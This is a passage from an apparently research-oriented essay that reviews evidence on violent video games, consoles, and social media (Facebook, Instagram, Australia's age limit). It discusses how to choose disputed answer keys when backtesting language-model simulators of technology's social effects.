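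Part of the difference comes from statistical adjustment. Ferguson used effects that remained after adjusting for other influences on a child, and a commentary, *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015), called that choice unjustified. There is a case for each approach. Boys play more violent games than girls and get into more fights, so a comparison that ignores sex will overstate the games' effect on fighting. But if a game makes a child aggressive, and losing friends as a result makes the child more aggressive still, adjusting for friendships would hide part of the harm.

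Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning the games at random, but they usually measure behaviour minutes after play. Studies that follow the same children for months or years matter more for a backtest of long-term effects. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 of these studies, with over 17,000 participants and gaps of three months to four years between measurements. Every estimate adjusted for how aggressive the participants were at the start. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) covered much the same literature and some newer studies, with about 21,000 young people in total, and used an analysis plan filed in advance.

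| Pooled estimate | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues, adjusting for earlier aggression | 0.106 | 0.078 to 0.134 |
| Prescott and colleagues, with all available adjustments | 0.078 | 0.053 to 0.102 |
| Drummond and colleagues, all 28 samples | 0.059 | 0.034 to 0.084 |
| Drummond and colleagues, the 10 studies with the best methods | 0.012 | −0.010 to 0.034 |

The two middle estimates are compatible because their intervals mostly overlap. Yet Prescott and colleagues concluded that playing violent games is related to later aggression, while Drummond and colleagues concluded that the studies do not support a substantive long-term link.

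### Two readings of a small number

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, which is 0.6% for a correlation of 0.078 and 0.35% for 0.059. According to Scientific American, Ferguson regards an effect of this size as essentially meaningless and thinks it may be an artefact of flawed studies.

The same number looks more serious when applied to the most aggressive teenagers. If the whole 0.078 is causal, heavy players of violent games (one standard deviation above average) will be about 0.16 standard deviations more aggressive than light players (one standard deviation below). That would move a typical teenager only from the 50th percentile to the 56th. But if aggression follows a bell curve and 5% of light players are aggressive enough to cause serious trouble, nearly 7% of heavy players will be. A million heavy players would then include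 about 18,000 more such teenagers than a million light players. With the 0.012 that Drummond and colleagues found in the studies with the best methods, the difference is about 2,500.

Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat correlations below 0.10 as too small to support the theory, because weak methods can easily produce correlations of that size on their own. One of their reviewers wanted the threshold at 0.04 and another at 0.2, a sign of how little the field agrees. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard tried to reconcile three rival meta-analyses by looking at how the effects in them were distributed. As the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* explains, they found that most effects were slightly above zero and saw considerable agreement on a small harm. The critics replied in *Divergent meta-analyses do not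 present uniform evidence that violent video game content* that this approach treats analyses of unequal quality as if they were equally sound.

The more important disagreement is about study quality. Drummond and colleagues gave each study up to six points for practices such as using independent ratings of a game's violence and filing the analysis plan in advance. The average effect was 0.026 in studies with a standardised measure of aggression and 0.113 in the others. A researcher who can decide afterwards which answers count as aggression has more chances to find an effect, so this pattern suggests the usual estimates are too high. Effects were also slightly smaller in studies with longer gaps between measurements, which does not fit well with the idea that harm builds up over years.

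Ferguson is an author of both that analysis and the one from 2015, so the two are not independent evidence against a link. Other researchers have reached similar results. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds what they played, used official ratings to judge the violence, and asked a parent or carer about the teenager's behaviour. They filed their plan in advance and found no link. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, had adults play *Grand Theft Auto V*, a gentle life simulation or nothing every day for two months, and found no significant change in aggression.

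Researchers still disagree about whether violent games cause harm. In 2026 Teng and Bushman reanalysed a two-year study of Czech adolescents and rejected its conclusion that the evidence for harm was limited. The original researchers, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, replied in June in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026). They had scored each child by the most violent of up to three games the child played, while Teng and Bushman had multiplied the games' average violence rating by playing time. They say some of those averages were wrong. For example, one participant played games rated 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the reanalysis had 4. When Lacko and colleagues tried several ways of scoring violence, some individual results changed, but no method consistently showed that violent games reduced empathy or increased aggression.

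A long-term effect as large as 0.2 now looks very unlikely. The better studies suggest an effect close to zero but cannot rule out one of 0.03, which people concerned about rare, serious violence could reasonably consider worth knowing about.

### Crime after a big release

Economists have tried using police records instead of questionnaires. Popular games sell most of their copies within weeks of release, so a violent one should produce a burst of violent play across the country. Cunningham and colleagues compared weekly sales of the top 50 console games with crimes reported in the United States from 2005 to 2008. They used reviewers' scores to isolate the part of sales that came from a game's quality, because bad weather or unemployment could affect both sales and crime.

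Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward expected two opposing effects: violent games may make players more aggressive, but people who are playing are not out committing crimes. A 10% rise in sales of intensely violent games was associated with at most 0.1% less crime, and the same rise for other games with at most 0.25% less. The smaller reduction for violent games could mean that they provoke some crime but prevent more by keeping players occupied. Using data to 2011, their *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (2016) found no increase in crime and perhaps a decrease. Jiranaphawiboon's *Does video game violence decrease violent crime?* extended the sales data to 2014 and found fewer assaults by young men in weeks when intensely violent games sold well.

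Impink, Kielty and colleagues (2020), in *Violent Video Games and Crime*, found the opposite in the same country and nearly the same years. After the release of best-selling games rated for adults, crime rose by 8% among young people and 2% among adults. It did not rise after the release of best-selling games rated for everyone, or in counties that ban alcohol sales. An 8% rise in youth crime is a lot to attribute to one game, since most of its buyers commit no crimes. Releases are also seasonal, with sales peaking before Christmas, so it is hard to separate a game's effect from the season's using only national release dates.

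An answer key should therefore leave the direction of this effect open. Knowing the direction would be of little use in a long-term backtest anyway, because these studies measure changes over a few weeks.

### The console lotteries

The best natural experiment on games concerns mental health. During the Covid-19 pandemic, demand for the Nintendo Switch and the PlayStation 5 (PS5) exceeded supply, so Japanese shops held lotteries for the right to buy one. Egami, Rahman and colleagues compared winners with losers in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (2024). They had 97,602 responses from five rounds of online surveys of people aged 10 to 69, held between December 2020 and March 2022. Of these, 8,192 came from people who had entered a lottery, 1,773 for a Switch and 6,419 for a PS5. About half of the Switch entrants and about a fifth of the PS5 entrants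 had won.

Winners played about half an hour more a day than losers. Switch winners scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than losers on a six-question scale of psychological distress (95% interval 0.13 to 0.24), and PS5 winners scored 0.08 lower. PS5 winners also scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on life satisfaction.

Some winners did not buy the console and some losers got one elsewhere, so the effect of winning understates the effect of owning. The standard correction is

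effect of owning = effect of winning ÷ rise in ownership caused by winning.

| Effect of owning, in standard deviations | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, reduction in distress | 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| PS5, reduction in distress | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| PS5, gain in life satisfaction | 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.31 |

The Switch figure is very large for a games console. It implies that winning raised ownership by only about 30 percentage points (0.18 ÷ 0.60), so the correction more than triples the measured difference, along with any error in it. The correction also assumes that winning affects people only through the console, but winning a lottery is pleasant in itself and losing one repeatedly is annoying. Egami and colleagues raise the related concern that they could not fully account for how many times people had entered and lost, but they found similar results when they limited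 the comparison to a short period.

The pandemic probably enlarged the benefit. People were more distressed than usual, and those in greater distress gained more. People also had fewer other things to do, so an hour of gaming was less likely to replace an hour of sport. The surveys ended in March 2022, so they cannot show whether the gains lasted.

Simply comparing players with non-players in the same surveys would have led to a different conclusion. Two of the five estimates from that comparison linked gaming with more distress, even after adjustment for background. Some unhappy people seem to have taken up gaming, as some in Germany did with television.

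*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* bases the conclusion in its title on a study of nearly 39,000 players, whose playing time came from the games companies' own records. The study followed people who already had a game and looked at what happened when they played more or less of it. The Japanese winners got a console they had been queuing for, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A backtest question about "video games" would have to specify whether it means getting a console or spending more time on a game people already have, just as a question about television would have to distinguish getting a first set from getting an extra channel.

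The Switch helped younger people more than older ones, while the PS5 helped adolescents less than adults. Egami and colleagues suggest that families often play the Switch together, whereas a teenager playing a PS5 alone in a bedroom may cause arguments. They did not test this explanation directly, but a simulation of a household should be able to predict this kind of difference.

### Work, study and compulsive play

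Cunningham and colleagues describe a study by Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner of college students who were assigned roommates at random. Students whose roommate had a console studied less and got worse grades. This is good evidence for one of the oldest complaints about video games, that they take time away from schoolwork, at least among students whose roommate has a console.

Some of the time spent on games may also have come from paid work. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) used American time diaries to study men aged 21 to 30. Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, these men increased their recreational computer use, including games, by 60%, or 2.7 hours a week. They were also working less, so part of the increase could have come from having more free time. To estimate how much, Aguiar and colleagues used differences in the amount of work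 available across states and industries to measure how young men divide extra leisure. A 1% increase in leisure went with a 2.5% increase in computer time. On that basis, the extra leisure explained a rise of 22%, and they attributed the other 38 percentage points to better games and other computer entertainment.

They then calculated that this improvement would lead young men to choose more leisure and work 2.2% fewer hours, or about 50 minutes less a week. This is nearly half of the total decline in young men's hours. In an earlier working paper, Aguiar and colleagues estimated a fall of between 1.5% and 3.0%.

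The calculation is careful, but its last step rests on economic theory because there was no comparison group of young men without the better games. For television, theoretical models of work and leisure predicted a larger effect than Fenton and Koenig measured when stations opened, so the figure for games may also be too high. That figure also includes other computer leisure, such as social media.

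Evidence on compulsive play is weaker still. The World Health Organization now lists gaming disorder in its classification of diseases, and *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* notes that China has limited young people to an hour of play a day. But researchers do not agree on how much play is too much, and most of the evidence compares heavy players with other people. In Japan, Egami and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when people played for more than three hours a day. Winning a console increased anyone's play by at most about four hours a day, so they could not say what happens when a person suddenly starts playing all day. Aguiar and colleagues could not test whether games are habit-forming. There is no good estimate of how often games cause compulsive play, as opposed to attracting people who would have done something else compulsively, so an answer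 key should treat that frequency as unknown.

### What people feared

People have feared violent video games for nearly as long as the games have existed. In 1976 the arcade game *Death Race* let players run over fleeing figures, and a psychologist at the National Safety Council objected that the player was taking part in violence instead of watching it. In 1982 the US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, said that games were making children addicted "body and soul". He admitted there was no scientific evidence yet but expected some soon. Parents and town councils worried that children were skipping school and spending their lunch money in arcades.

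Forty years later, some evidence supports the worry that games hurt schoolwork. Koop expected evidence on aggression, and researchers have since produced a lot of it, but it has not settled the question. Some players do seem to be addicted, but nobody has shown that the typical player is. Few of the adults who were alarmed in 1982 would have guessed that a console could make people happier on average, or that economists would blame games for grown men working less.

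Cunningham and colleagues trace similar fears back through comic books to the crime stories of the 19th century. A time-locked model's training data will include many of these complaints, so the model could predict that violent games make children violent simply by repeating what people had written about earlier amusements. Whether that prediction counts as correct in a backtest depends on who decides the right answer.

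### Scoring against a disputed key

Suppose one simulator predicts that violent play has no long-term effect on aggression, and another predicts an effect of 0.08. Scored against Prescott and colleagues' estimate of 0.078, the first is off by 0.078 and the second by 0.002. Scored against the 0.012 that Drummond and colleagues found in the better studies, the first is off by 0.012 and the second by 0.068. The first simulator is more accurate if the reference value is below 0.04, and the second if it is above. The interval around Drummond and colleagues' overall estimate includes values on both sides of 0.04.

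A researcher could accept any prediction within the range of serious estimates, which here runs from about −0.01 to 0.13. Both simulators would pass, so the test would leave unresolved the question people have argued about for decades. It would still catch gross exaggeration, a common fault in simulators. If the true effect is 0.05 and a simulator overstates it fivefold, as Park and colleagues' better-informed simulators typically did in short experiments, it will predict 0.25 and fail. But if the true effect is 0.012, the same exaggeration gives 0.06 and passes. The range can also become very wide if every defensible analysis counts. *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices* reports a single medical comparison analyzed in 9,216 ways to see how much such choices could change the answer.

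Using only the strongest designs gives a clearer answer key, but the two camps disagree about which designs are strongest. Anderson and colleagues also applied strict quality criteria and concluded that violent games cause aggression. One criterion was that the comparison group should play a game with little violence, and *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* points out that researchers differ about which games qualify. Drummond and colleagues' criteria favoured studies with plans filed in advance. There were only two, both led by Ferguson. The strongest evidence can also come from an unusual situation. The lotteries are a better design than any survey of teenagers, but their results come from people who badly wanted a console during a pandemic.

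The researcher could also drop aggression. The score would then not depend on the dispute, but the test would omit the effect that people feared most. If researchers always dropped disputed outcomes, the backtest would contain only the effects that were easiest to measure, and few would remain for games. A good score would then be little evidence that the simulation can predict the other effects.

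| Outcome | Exposure | Estimate | Use in a backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression in adolescents | One standard deviation more violent play | About 0 to 0.1 standard deviations | As a range, to catch exaggeration |
| Crime | Release of a popular violent game | Studies disagree on direction | Leave out |
| Psychological distress | Owning a new console during the pandemic | Down 0.12 (PS5) or 0.60 (Switch) standard deviations | Direction only |
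| Life satisfaction | Owning a PS5 during the pandemic | Up 0.23 standard deviations | Direction, and perhaps size |
| Study time and grades | A roommate with a console | Down | Direction only |
| Young men's working hours | Better games and computer leisure, 2004–2017 | Down about 2% | Direction, with caution |
| Compulsive play | Any | No good causal estimate | Leave out |

A simulator could also be tested on something both camps can check. They disagree about whether games cause aggression, but anyone can look up what the 1,004 British teenagers played and how their parents rated their behaviour. The simulator could role-play those families and fill in the same questionnaires, producing a correlation to compare with the real one. A good match would not show that the simulator correctly models the effects of games, since it might have copied the differences between families that buy violent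 games and families that do not. A large correlation where the real families showed none would be a clear failure, whether or not games cause aggression.

The researcher has to choose the answer key before seeing the simulator's answers. Published estimates range from 0.01 to 0.11, so almost any modest prediction will match a published meta-analysis, and someone who picks the key afterwards can make most simulators look good.

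## Social media

Facebook's first users needed an email address from a college that the company had admitted. As a result, for two and a half years social media had a specific arrival date in each place, which video games never had. This gives the answer key one strong natural experiment. Of the three technologies, social media is the closest to AI companionship, because people use it largely for contact with others and worry about similar effects, such as loneliness and depression. It is also the newest, so most of the good measurements cover only weeks or a few years.

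### The internet paradox

Researchers began measuring online social life before social media existed. In 1995 and 1996, a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection, recorded how much each person used the internet, and surveyed them before and after. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, their circles of friends shrank, and they became lonelier, more stressed and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people had used the internet mostly to communicate, which usually does people good. *Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* recalls that the findings captured national attention.

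*Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes a further survey of 208 members of the original families in February 1998, two to three years after they first went online. Of the earlier harmful effects, only the increase in stress remained. Greater internet use was at first associated with a rise in depressive symptoms, but in the later period it was associated with a fall.

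From 1998 to 1999, the team also followed 446 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Heavier internet use was associated with larger social circles (a coefficient of 0.12 for local friends), more time with friends and family in person, and more trust in people, but also with slightly more stress and less knowledge of Pittsburgh. The benefits went mainly to extraverts. Introverts who used the internet more became lonelier and thought less of themselves.

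Kiesler and colleagues suspect that the internet had changed more than its users. The number of Americans with home access more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, which brought many of the families' friends online, and instant messaging had arrived. By 1998, the original families showed much the same pattern as people who joined the study that year, which supports this explanation. But the original group had more teenagers and computer novices, and people may also get better at using a new technology.

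Both studies compared heavier users with lighter ones, so the results might have another explanation: teenagers who became lonely for some other reason might have gone online more. The researchers tried to rule this out in 1998 by offering free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and $225 to the rest. Within six months, 84% of the households given money had bought internet access, while 94% of those offered free service had it. The ten-point difference was too small to be useful, and the team had to drop the experiment.

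A careful study that followed real people for over a year gave an answer that did not hold a year later. A simulator that predicted in 1995 that home internet use would make people lonelier would have scored well in 1998 and badly in 2001. Each entry in the answer key therefore needs a date and, ideally, a note of how many of a person's friends were using the technology at the time. Of the models with cutoffs between 1999 and 2003 that could be used to forecast social media, the earliest may have been trained on the alarming headlines but not the correction. If the 1999 and 2003 models give different forecasts for Facebook, the reason may be recent news coverage rather than a difference in forecasting ability.

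### Facebook reaches the colleges

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, it gradually admitted other colleges, partly because it had few servers and partly to seem exclusive. Students joined almost at once, and by September 2005 about 85% of those at the admitted colleges had a profile. In early 2006, nearly three-quarters of users logged in every day.

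In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which used to list the colleges. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges gave their students between 2000 and 2008. They then applied difference-in-differences, the method economists used for television, with colleges in place of towns.

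Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The standard error was 0.033, so the plausible range is about 0.02 to 0.15. The central estimate would move a typical student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to the 53rd. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, and that it is about a fifth as large as the effect of losing a job on mental health.

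Facebook reached selective colleges first, and their students were richer and already in worse mental health. This would bias the result if those students' mental health had already been worsening faster, but surveys from before Facebook's arrival show no sign of that. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college and time who had different lengths of exposure because they had enrolled in different years. If anything, the effect grew with exposure, for up to two and a half years.

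The researchers think the cause was unfavourable comparison with other people. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families, or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed how much students thought their peers drank, but it did not detectably change how much they drank themselves. There was no significant evidence that wasting time online caused the harm. Unfavourable comparison fits the results well, but so does a slightly different explanation. If students began organising parties on Facebook, those living off campus may have suffered from missing more parties, whether or not they saw the photographs.

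Braghieri and colleagues also estimate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This estimate is much less certain, as they acknowledge, because it assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for fifteen years and did not build up with use. Their own results suggest that it may build up, and the Pittsburgh families give reason to doubt that an effect stays the same over time. The answer key should include the effect measured in 2004–2008 but not the 24% estimate.

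### Paying people to leave

Other economists have run true experiments by paying people to stop using social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, studied about 1,700 Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 or less to give it up for a month. They paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The people who deactivated spent more time with friends and family, watched more television alone and knew less about the news. They felt less depressed, by 0.09 standard deviations.

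*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that followed in 2020, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid people to stay off one of the platforms for the six weeks before the presidential election, while a comparison group stayed off for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result seems to come from people over 35 and the Instagram result from women under 25, although Allcott and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

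An improvement of 0.060 moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. After a post on X called the results shocking, Reason (2025) replied that the study had found little evidence of harm, and noted that eight of the study's 27 authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms. The average effect is small, and it comes from five extra weeks away during an election campaign, when Facebook may have been unusually unpleasant.

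It would be natural to reverse the sign and conclude that Facebook made its users worse off by 0.060 standard deviations. That doesn't follow, because the people who left did so alone. Let W(1, s) be the wellbeing of someone on the platform when a share s of their friends are on it too, and W(0, s) the wellbeing of someone who stays off it. The effect of a whole society adopting the platform on one of its users is

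W(1, s) − W(0, 0) = [W(1, s) − W(0, s)] + [W(0, s) − W(0, 0)].

The bracket containing W(1, s) is the direct effect, the difference that a person's own account makes when their friends have accounts. The other bracket is the bystander effect, the difference that friends' accounts make to someone who has no account. An experiment that pays scattered individuals to leave social media measures only the direct effect.

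The experiments are compatible with adoption having either a negative or a positive total effect on users. Suppose the direct effect is −0.06 standard deviations. If people without accounts miss invitations and become lonelier, the bystander effect might be −0.10, and the total effect on a user would be −0.16. If friends on the platform organise more parties and invite everyone, the bystander effect might be +0.10, and the total would be +0.04.

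Someone who left Facebook in 2020 had also spent years forming habits and friendships around it and could turn to many similar apps, whereas a student in 2004 had almost no such apps. Paid volunteers also know what the researchers are studying, which can affect the feelings they report.

Some evidence suggests that the bystander effect is small. Facebook's arrival at a college, which includes both effects, worsened severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations, close to the 0.09 improvement from leaving Facebook in 2018. Braghieri and colleagues note that this similarity would make sense if most of the harm came from a person's own use. They rightly advise caution, because the two figures come from different populations and from versions of Facebook more than a decade apart.

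### The argument about teenagers

Between 2008 and 2018, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83%. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline in young people's mental health. He wants parents to withhold smartphones until children are 14 and schools to ban them. According to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, the book contributed hugely to public concern.

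The timing is one of Haidt's strongest arguments. Depression among teenagers rose in several countries in the early 2010s, as smartphones spread, and it rose most among girls, who use social media more than boys do. Natural experiments, including the Facebook study, add some support. Braghieri and colleagues also cite Donati and colleagues, who found that access to fast internet increased mental disorders among young adults in Italy. Plausibly Exogenous (2025), in *Mental Health*, lists a similar study of Spain by Arenas-Arroyo, with "widening gender gap in adolescent mental health" in its title, which uses hospital records and the uneven spread of fibre-optic connections. Changes in how people describe their feelings affect hospital records less than surveys, though the records still depend on who seeks help. Fast internet also brings games, films and pornography, so neither study isolates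 the effect of social media.

The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature*, replied that researchers have looked hard for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones. She also argued that young people who already have problems may use social media more. The best-known figure supporting small effects comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's 2019 analysis of surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Newer surveys also leave cause and effect unclear. Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media* describes one in which teenagers who had started younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, which could mean that early use does harm or that unhappy children start early.

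The two sides are partly discussing different effects. Orben and Przybylski compared teenagers who used more technology with those who used less, often within the same schools. If social media changed school life for everybody, including those who hardly use it, that comparison would miss most of the change. Haidt can therefore accept the 0.4% figure and still be right. But the rise in depression doesn't prove that he is, because other things also changed in the early 2010s, including how willing young people were to talk about their mental health.

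Haidt needs evidence from whole communities, and the Facebook study is the best available. It makes some average harm more likely than none. But it covers college students using a simple website, mostly before smartphones, and nobody has a comparable estimate for thirteen-year-olds on TikTok. An answer key should leave the cause of the national trend unresolved.

### Australia's age limit

A law that removed a whole age group from social media would come much closer to reversing adoption than paying individuals to stop using it does. Australia has been trying this since 10 December 2025, when it began requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts.

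*Early days, early insights* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the first official results. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the law took effect to 42.1% three months later. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. According to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*, the share using social media fell by only five percentage points. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

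This does not show that social media has no effect on wellbeing. If giving it up improves a child's wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations, and five children in a hundred gave it up, the average would rise by 0.003 standard deviations. CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reports that the main analysis covered 803 children, and the sampling error in an average of that many is roughly ten times that rise.

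Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents for an independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*. They also found that most of those under 16, more than 85%, still used the restricted platforms. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. They found no clear difference in use between teenagers just under 16 and those just over it, but they had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 45 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten. The comparison could also hide part of the law's effect, because fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds are often friends, and if some of the younger ones leave a platform, the older ones may use it less too.

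Children's views of their peers changed more than their feelings did. The share who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who agreed that those without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. eSafety had no comparison group outside Australia, and a national publicity campaign could have caused some of these declines. Still, if the pressure to use social media comes from other people using it, these views should change first.

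The British government announced a similar limit in June 2026, the French National Assembly has passed one for children under 15, and Barnes and colleagues list Denmark, Spain and Malaysia among the countries considering one. No results from these countries seem to have appeared by early December 2026. eSafety plans a 24-month survey for late 2027, so researchers could use a current simulator to forecast the results now, with no risk of leakage.

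### Users who would prefer no platform

If people stay on social media mainly because their friends are there, some of them may wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked how much each student would want to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the student would want if all the participating students at their college were also being paid to leave. Finally, they asked whether the student would want to be paid to have everyone's account deactivated, including their own, or would pay for it to happen. The answers could have real consequences because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a college.

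The amounts below are averages from Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 working paper, which covered more than 1,000 students.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users leaving alone | Want $59 | Want $47 |
| Users leaving while others are paid to leave | Want $40 | Want $36 |
| Users, if everyone has to leave | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |
| Non-users, if everyone has to leave | Would pay $67 | Would pay $39 |
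| Active users who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

Users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. This is the bystander effect from the earlier equation, measured in dollars. A student who quits alone loses the platform and also has to live among people who still use it. Most economists assume that people who use a product benefit from its existence, but this is false for about half of these users.

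The students might simply have disapproved of big technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which people still valued even when everyone would lose them. This rules out a general dislike of apps, but not a dislike of TikTok in particular. Some disapproval may be involved, since people without an account were willing to pay most. The students may also have guessed wrongly about life without the platform. They thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had about a 45% chance of happening, so most probably took the question fairly seriously.

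Students use Instagram heavily and want $47 to stop for a month, and people who do stop feel better by an amount that few would notice. Yet nearly half of the student users would be better off, by their own valuation, if the platform vanished. People's use of a technology and its effect on their mood are therefore not enough to tell whether they are glad that it exists. The same could be true of AI companions. Whether a backtest can check a forecast of that kind of judgement is a separate problem.

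| Outcome | Exposure | Estimate | Use in a backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and social contact | Heavier home internet use | Worse in 1995–97, neutral or better by 1998–99 | Only with a date |
| Students' mental health | Facebook's arrival at their college, 2004–06 | Worse by 0.085 standard deviations | Direction and size |
| Emotional state | Six weeks off Facebook instead of one, 2020 | Better by 0.060 standard deviations | Direction and size |
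| Emotional state | Six weeks off Instagram instead of one, 2020 | Better by 0.041 standard deviations | Direction and size |
| Gap between girls' and boys' mental health | Fast internet in Spain | Wider | Direction only |
| Children's wellbeing | Australian age limit, after three months | Little or no change | Too early |
| Value to student users | Leaving alone or together | Positive alone, negative together | Change of sign |

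### Simulating a person's friends

A simulator that simulates one person at a time can estimate only the direct effect of Facebook, because a simulated student's friends are the same in the branch with Facebook and the branch without it. If the prompt doesn't mention the friends, the model's output will still depend on assumptions about them, and the researcher will not know what those assumptions are.

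A simulator should have to predict how many people adopt a technology as well as what happens to them afterwards. If the prompt states that 85% of a student's classmates have joined a social network, the simulator might be able to predict how the student feels, but the researcher has already supplied the most important part of the forecast. People in 2003 did not know that students would join within days, or that staying away would become awkward.

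A simulation would need to model a whole college twice, once with Facebook and once without, and let the students influence one another. Besides the average effect, it should reproduce more specific findings. Students living off campus should do worse than fraternity members, and students should change their beliefs about how much others drink without drinking more themselves. In a later version of the same college, simulated users should want to be paid to quit TikTok by themselves but be willing to pay for everyone to quit.

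Some effects cannot appear in a simulation of isolated people. Braghieri and colleagues cite studies in which the spread of VK, a Russian social network, increased participation in protests, and the spread of VK and Twitter increased hate crimes. A simulated VK user cannot join a protest if the simulation includes nobody else. The experience of the Pittsburgh families suggests that other people's adoption can also have good effects, since going online seems to have become more rewarding once friends were there. A researcher should run the simulation with few, some and most people using the technology, because the effect may change from good to bad, or the reverse, as adoption grows.

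Simulating friends also makes existing faults more serious. Language models tend to make simulated people too similar, as Wu and colleagues found, and students with equally good social lives have nobody to envy. Exaggeration is probably worse. Suppose a platform changes each student's mood directly by d, and each student's mood also moves by a fraction b of the average change among their friends. Once everyone has adjusted, the average change x satisfies x = d + bx, so

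x = d ÷ (1 − b).

With a direct effect of −0.05 and b = 0.2, the total effect is about −0.06. If a simulator has the right direct effect but makes people too easily influenced, with b = 0.8, it gives a total of −0.25. Ignoring friends would give −0.05, which is closer to the correct total. A backtest on social media should score simulations with and without friends separately, to show whether including friends improves the forecasts.

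## How one backtest would be run and scored

This illustration uses television, the technology of the three with the best evidence to score forecasts against, and talkie, the largest model trained on text from before television spread. The measured effects are real, but the model's forecasts are invented because nobody has run the test.

### Describing television to a model from 1930

Talkie's training text probably includes early descriptions of television, but they would mislead a simulated family. *First Successful Television Broadcast*, a 1928 report, describes a General Electric demonstration in which people in three homes watched one man smoke a cigarette and another play the ukulele. The picture was three inches square and pink, and it drifted sideways unless somebody steadied it by hand, so a family would soon tire of watching it.

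Old forecasts offer better wording. Gilfillan (1912), in *The Future Home Theater*, imagined people throwing a switch in the sitting room to see and hear a play, a lecture or a ball game. (This is the Gilfillan who later listed the effects of radio with Ogburn.) Borrowing from that article, a researcher might write:

> A new kind of wireless set shows moving pictures as well as playing sound. It stands in the sitting room in a cabinet like a phonograph's, and the picture appears on a glass in the front. The family sees plays, ball games, speeches and comic turns as they happen in a distant city. Programmes run every evening, and advertisers pay for them.

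A program can check each word against a list of words printed before 1931, much as TypewriterLM's developers checked their training answers. The passage leaves out what people later did with their sets. It mentions advertisers and evening programmes, which seems fair because American radio already worked that way.

The simulation introduces television in 1931 rather than 1948 because talkie's training data contains almost nothing about the years between. The test therefore assumes that television would have had much the same effects seventeen years earlier. Ranke-4B's 1946 version would make that assumption unnecessary, if researchers could get access to it.

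### Outcomes and thresholds

A simulation almost never produces a difference of exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide how small a difference counts as no material effect. For test scores, *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) suggests a limit, with benchmarks based on the results of real trials. According to the Center for Global Development, Kraft examined nearly 750 trials and called an effect below 0.05 standard deviations small. One more preschool year with television raised scores by 0.02 standard deviations, which is within that limit.

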